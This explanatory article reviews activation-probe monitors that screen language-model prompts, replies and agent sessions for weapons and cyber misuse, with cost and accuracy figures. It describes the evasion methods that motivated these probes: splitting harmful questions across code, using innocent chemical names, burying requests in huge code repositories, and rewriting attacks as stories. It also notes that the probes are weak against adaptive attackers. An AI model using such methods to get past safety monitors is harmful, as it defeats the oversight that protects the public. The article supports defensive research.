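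The approach is also used beyond users' prompts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for the company's internal traffic, followed by a reviewer model.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

#### The 2025 study

Anthropic's earlier classifiers were separate language models. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested cheaper detectors that reuse the main model's hidden states.

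The detectors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written to get past other classifiers. The table compares the detectors with separate language models of different sizes by their recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Most of the costs for the detectors are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

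| Detector | Cost relative to the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | close to a separate model costing 25% |

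The first two probes went through the same training and differ only in how they score a new prompt. The moving-average probe scores each token separately and updates a running value:

e(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × e(t−1)

Here s(t) is the score of token t, and the running value e starts at 0. The prompt's final score is the highest value e reaches. One token with a score of 0.9 among tokens that score 0 raises e to only 0.45, but three such tokens in a row raise it to 0.79. A harmful passage can therefore produce a high final score however long the rest of the prompt is.

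The moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance when used as the first stage of a two-stage system. The probe was the better choice when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the main model's compute. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage filtered out some prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

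The test attacks targeted other classifiers rather than these detectors, so someone who could try many prompts against the probe might have found ways past it.

#### From prompts to whole exchanges

The 2026 system also monitors the model's replies, because attackers had found ways to get harmful content past classifiers that check prompts and replies separately. In one method, attackers split a harmful question into pieces, scatter them through a computer program and ask the model to put them together. The request may not be recognisable as harmful until the model starts to answer. In another, attackers tell the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so the reply looks harmless without the prompt.

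Anthropic's probe therefore scores every token of the prompt and the reply, whereas a last-token detector gives its verdict before the reply exists. In production it watches Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, taken before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

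If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier can therefore clear an exchange that the probe scored as suspicious, although the probe's score still counts toward the final score.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers did. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

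#### Traffic and cost

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment during December 2025, where it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. The true share of unsafe exchanges is unknown, but if it were one in 10,000, or 100 per million, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be false alarms.

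The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A high-risk attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
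| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost drops from 27.8 to 3.5 because a probe replaces the small first-stage model and less traffic is escalated. The small model accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost, so removing it leaves 27.8 × 0.23 = 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% lowers the cost to 3.5.

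The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. If the new system had the oldest system's rate of high-risk attacks, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the new system and the small-model design is even smaller. However, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found no method that worked on all eight questions.

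### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's probes read only the prompt, but they also use every token. Kramár and colleagues trained them on a layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They worked mostly on the problem that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

The long attacks surrounded a short harmful request with whole repositories of computer code. The matching safe prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The ordinary linear probe averages over all tokens, so a short request has almost no effect on its score in a prompt that long, and it missed 99% of the long attacks.

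#### MultiMax and rolling averages

Their first remedy was MultiMax, which uses the highest value at any token instead of an average:

score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

A small MLP turns each token's hidden state into a vector y. Each of the H "heads" has its own learned weights v and takes the highest value of v·y across all tokens, and the probe adds up these maximums. Harmless text can't dilute the score, but every extra token is another chance for a misleadingly high value.

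The selected probe limits this risk by sliding a ten-token window along the prompt, computing a weighted average of the token values in each window, and using the highest average. A real request usually covers several tokens, so its average can stay high, while a single odd token counts for less.

The table compares the main designs. The last column shows the weighted error across nine test sets, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

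| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long safe prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Learned token weights | 87.9% | 0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Learned token weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
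| Rolling averages (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

MultiMax solved the dilution problem but flagged 7.8% of the long safe prompts, far too many for ordinary traffic. The moving average also relies on the highest value in the text and did even worse, though it had worked well in Anthropic's 2025 study.

The rolling-average probe performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold increase in training compute. Its main weakness was in detecting disguised attacks. It missed 42.5% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as the prompted model missed.

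#### Pairing the probe with a prompted model

Google's two-stage design sends only uncertain cases to a language model. It passes prompts whose probe scores are below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini to judge. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, even the highest probe scores lead to a second check.

Using the probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A version that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. Sending more than the best share of prompts to Flash made the results worse, which again suggests that the two detectors make different mistakes.

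These results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't present the probes as a defence against determined attackers, because their methods did little to stop attacks adapted to the detector.

### Live monitoring for cyber misuse

An AI agent's session can become harmful long after the first prompt. For example, the agent may refuse one request, spend an hour on ordinary coding and then help with an attack. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that follows such sessions token by token and tries to find the harmful part.

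#### A probe with a memory

The probe reads one layer of Beam, at the input to block 26. They also tried blocks 23 and 30, but they don't give the model's total depth, so it is unclear how late these layers are. A small network compresses the 5,120 numbers in each hidden state to 64. A recurrent network then updates a memory of 128 numbers:

m(t) = (1 − g(t)) ⊙ m(t−1) + g(t) ⊙ c(t)

The vectors g(t) and c(t) depend on the current token. Each number in g(t) lies between 0 and 1 and sets what fraction of the corresponding number in the old memory m(t−1) is replaced with new content from c(t). The moving average in Anthropic's 2025 study is a simpler version, with g fixed at 0.5 and a single score in place of the memory. With a learned g, the probe can keep an early warning sign in memory through many irrelevant tokens, or discard it when the agent refuses.

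To train the probe to locate harm within conversations, Alfano and colleagues split about 52,000 of them into more than a million chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model answered a series of policy questions about each chunk, then labelled it harmful or harmless, or left it unlabelled if the answers led to conflicting verdicts.

#### Results against a text monitor

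The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to judge the same chunks. Both detectors use thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in validation data. For the coding sessions in the last row, Kimi K3 judged whole sessions and had a separate threshold.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
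| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The 20-point lead on harmful chunks overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. It still ranked chunks better across false positive rates up to 10%. On whole conversations, the two methods were almost equal at this threshold. The probe is therefore mainly better at finding which parts of a conversation are harmful.

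The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates on isolated cybersecurity requests, which differ from the long sessions in the probe's training data.

The recurrent probe's memory also helped it locate harm. An MLP probe that scored each token without a memory came within 1.4 points of the recurrent probe on whole conversations, but caught only 83.3% of harmful chunks.

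Alfano and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks on Beam. About 8.3% of the attempts had succeeded, and only 0.56% both succeeded and went undetected by the probe. Most alarms came before the model began its answer. But the attacking program had never received feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks designed to evade it.

### Running a probe inside a serving engine

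Serving engines such as vLLM usually combine tokens from many users' requests into one batch and rearrange the batch at every step. The code that runs a probe therefore has to track which request and token each hidden-state vector belongs to.

The open-source software in *Undercurrent* does this for vLLM and for Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models. The operator specifies the layers, tokens and probe in a short configuration file. The operator can choose the last token of the prompt, so the software can run the kind of detector that most research papers study.

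#### Stopping a request or only watching it

An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request. The operator can set a time limit for the probe and choose what happens if it runs over. Letting the request continue keeps the service available, but stopping it is safer when an unchecked answer could do serious harm. In vLLM, a stop takes effect at the next step at the earliest, so the model usually writes at least one more token.

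An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and can only report what it finds. If it falls behind, the software either discards some hidden states or makes the model wait. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, discarding did not slow generation but lost about half the hidden states. Making the model wait kept them all but cut tokens per second by 53%.

The developers timed ordinary probes only on GPT-2 running on a laptop processor. Eight inline MLP probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model took. The share could be larger on a GPU, where the model itself runs much faster.

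#### Reading the wrong vector

In Llama-type models, vLLM postpones adding a layer's output to the residual stream until the next layer begins. Software that saves only the layer's first output therefore gets the feed-forward output instead of the hidden state. The vector has the right length, so a probe would still return a score, but the score would be meaningless. *Undercurrent* adds the missing residual stream and checks that vLLM and Transformers give matching hidden states for the same prompt.

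The vLLM version is still experimental. The developers have tested it only with the model running in a single process, whereas services often split large models across several processes. They also advise against using a probe as the only safeguard.
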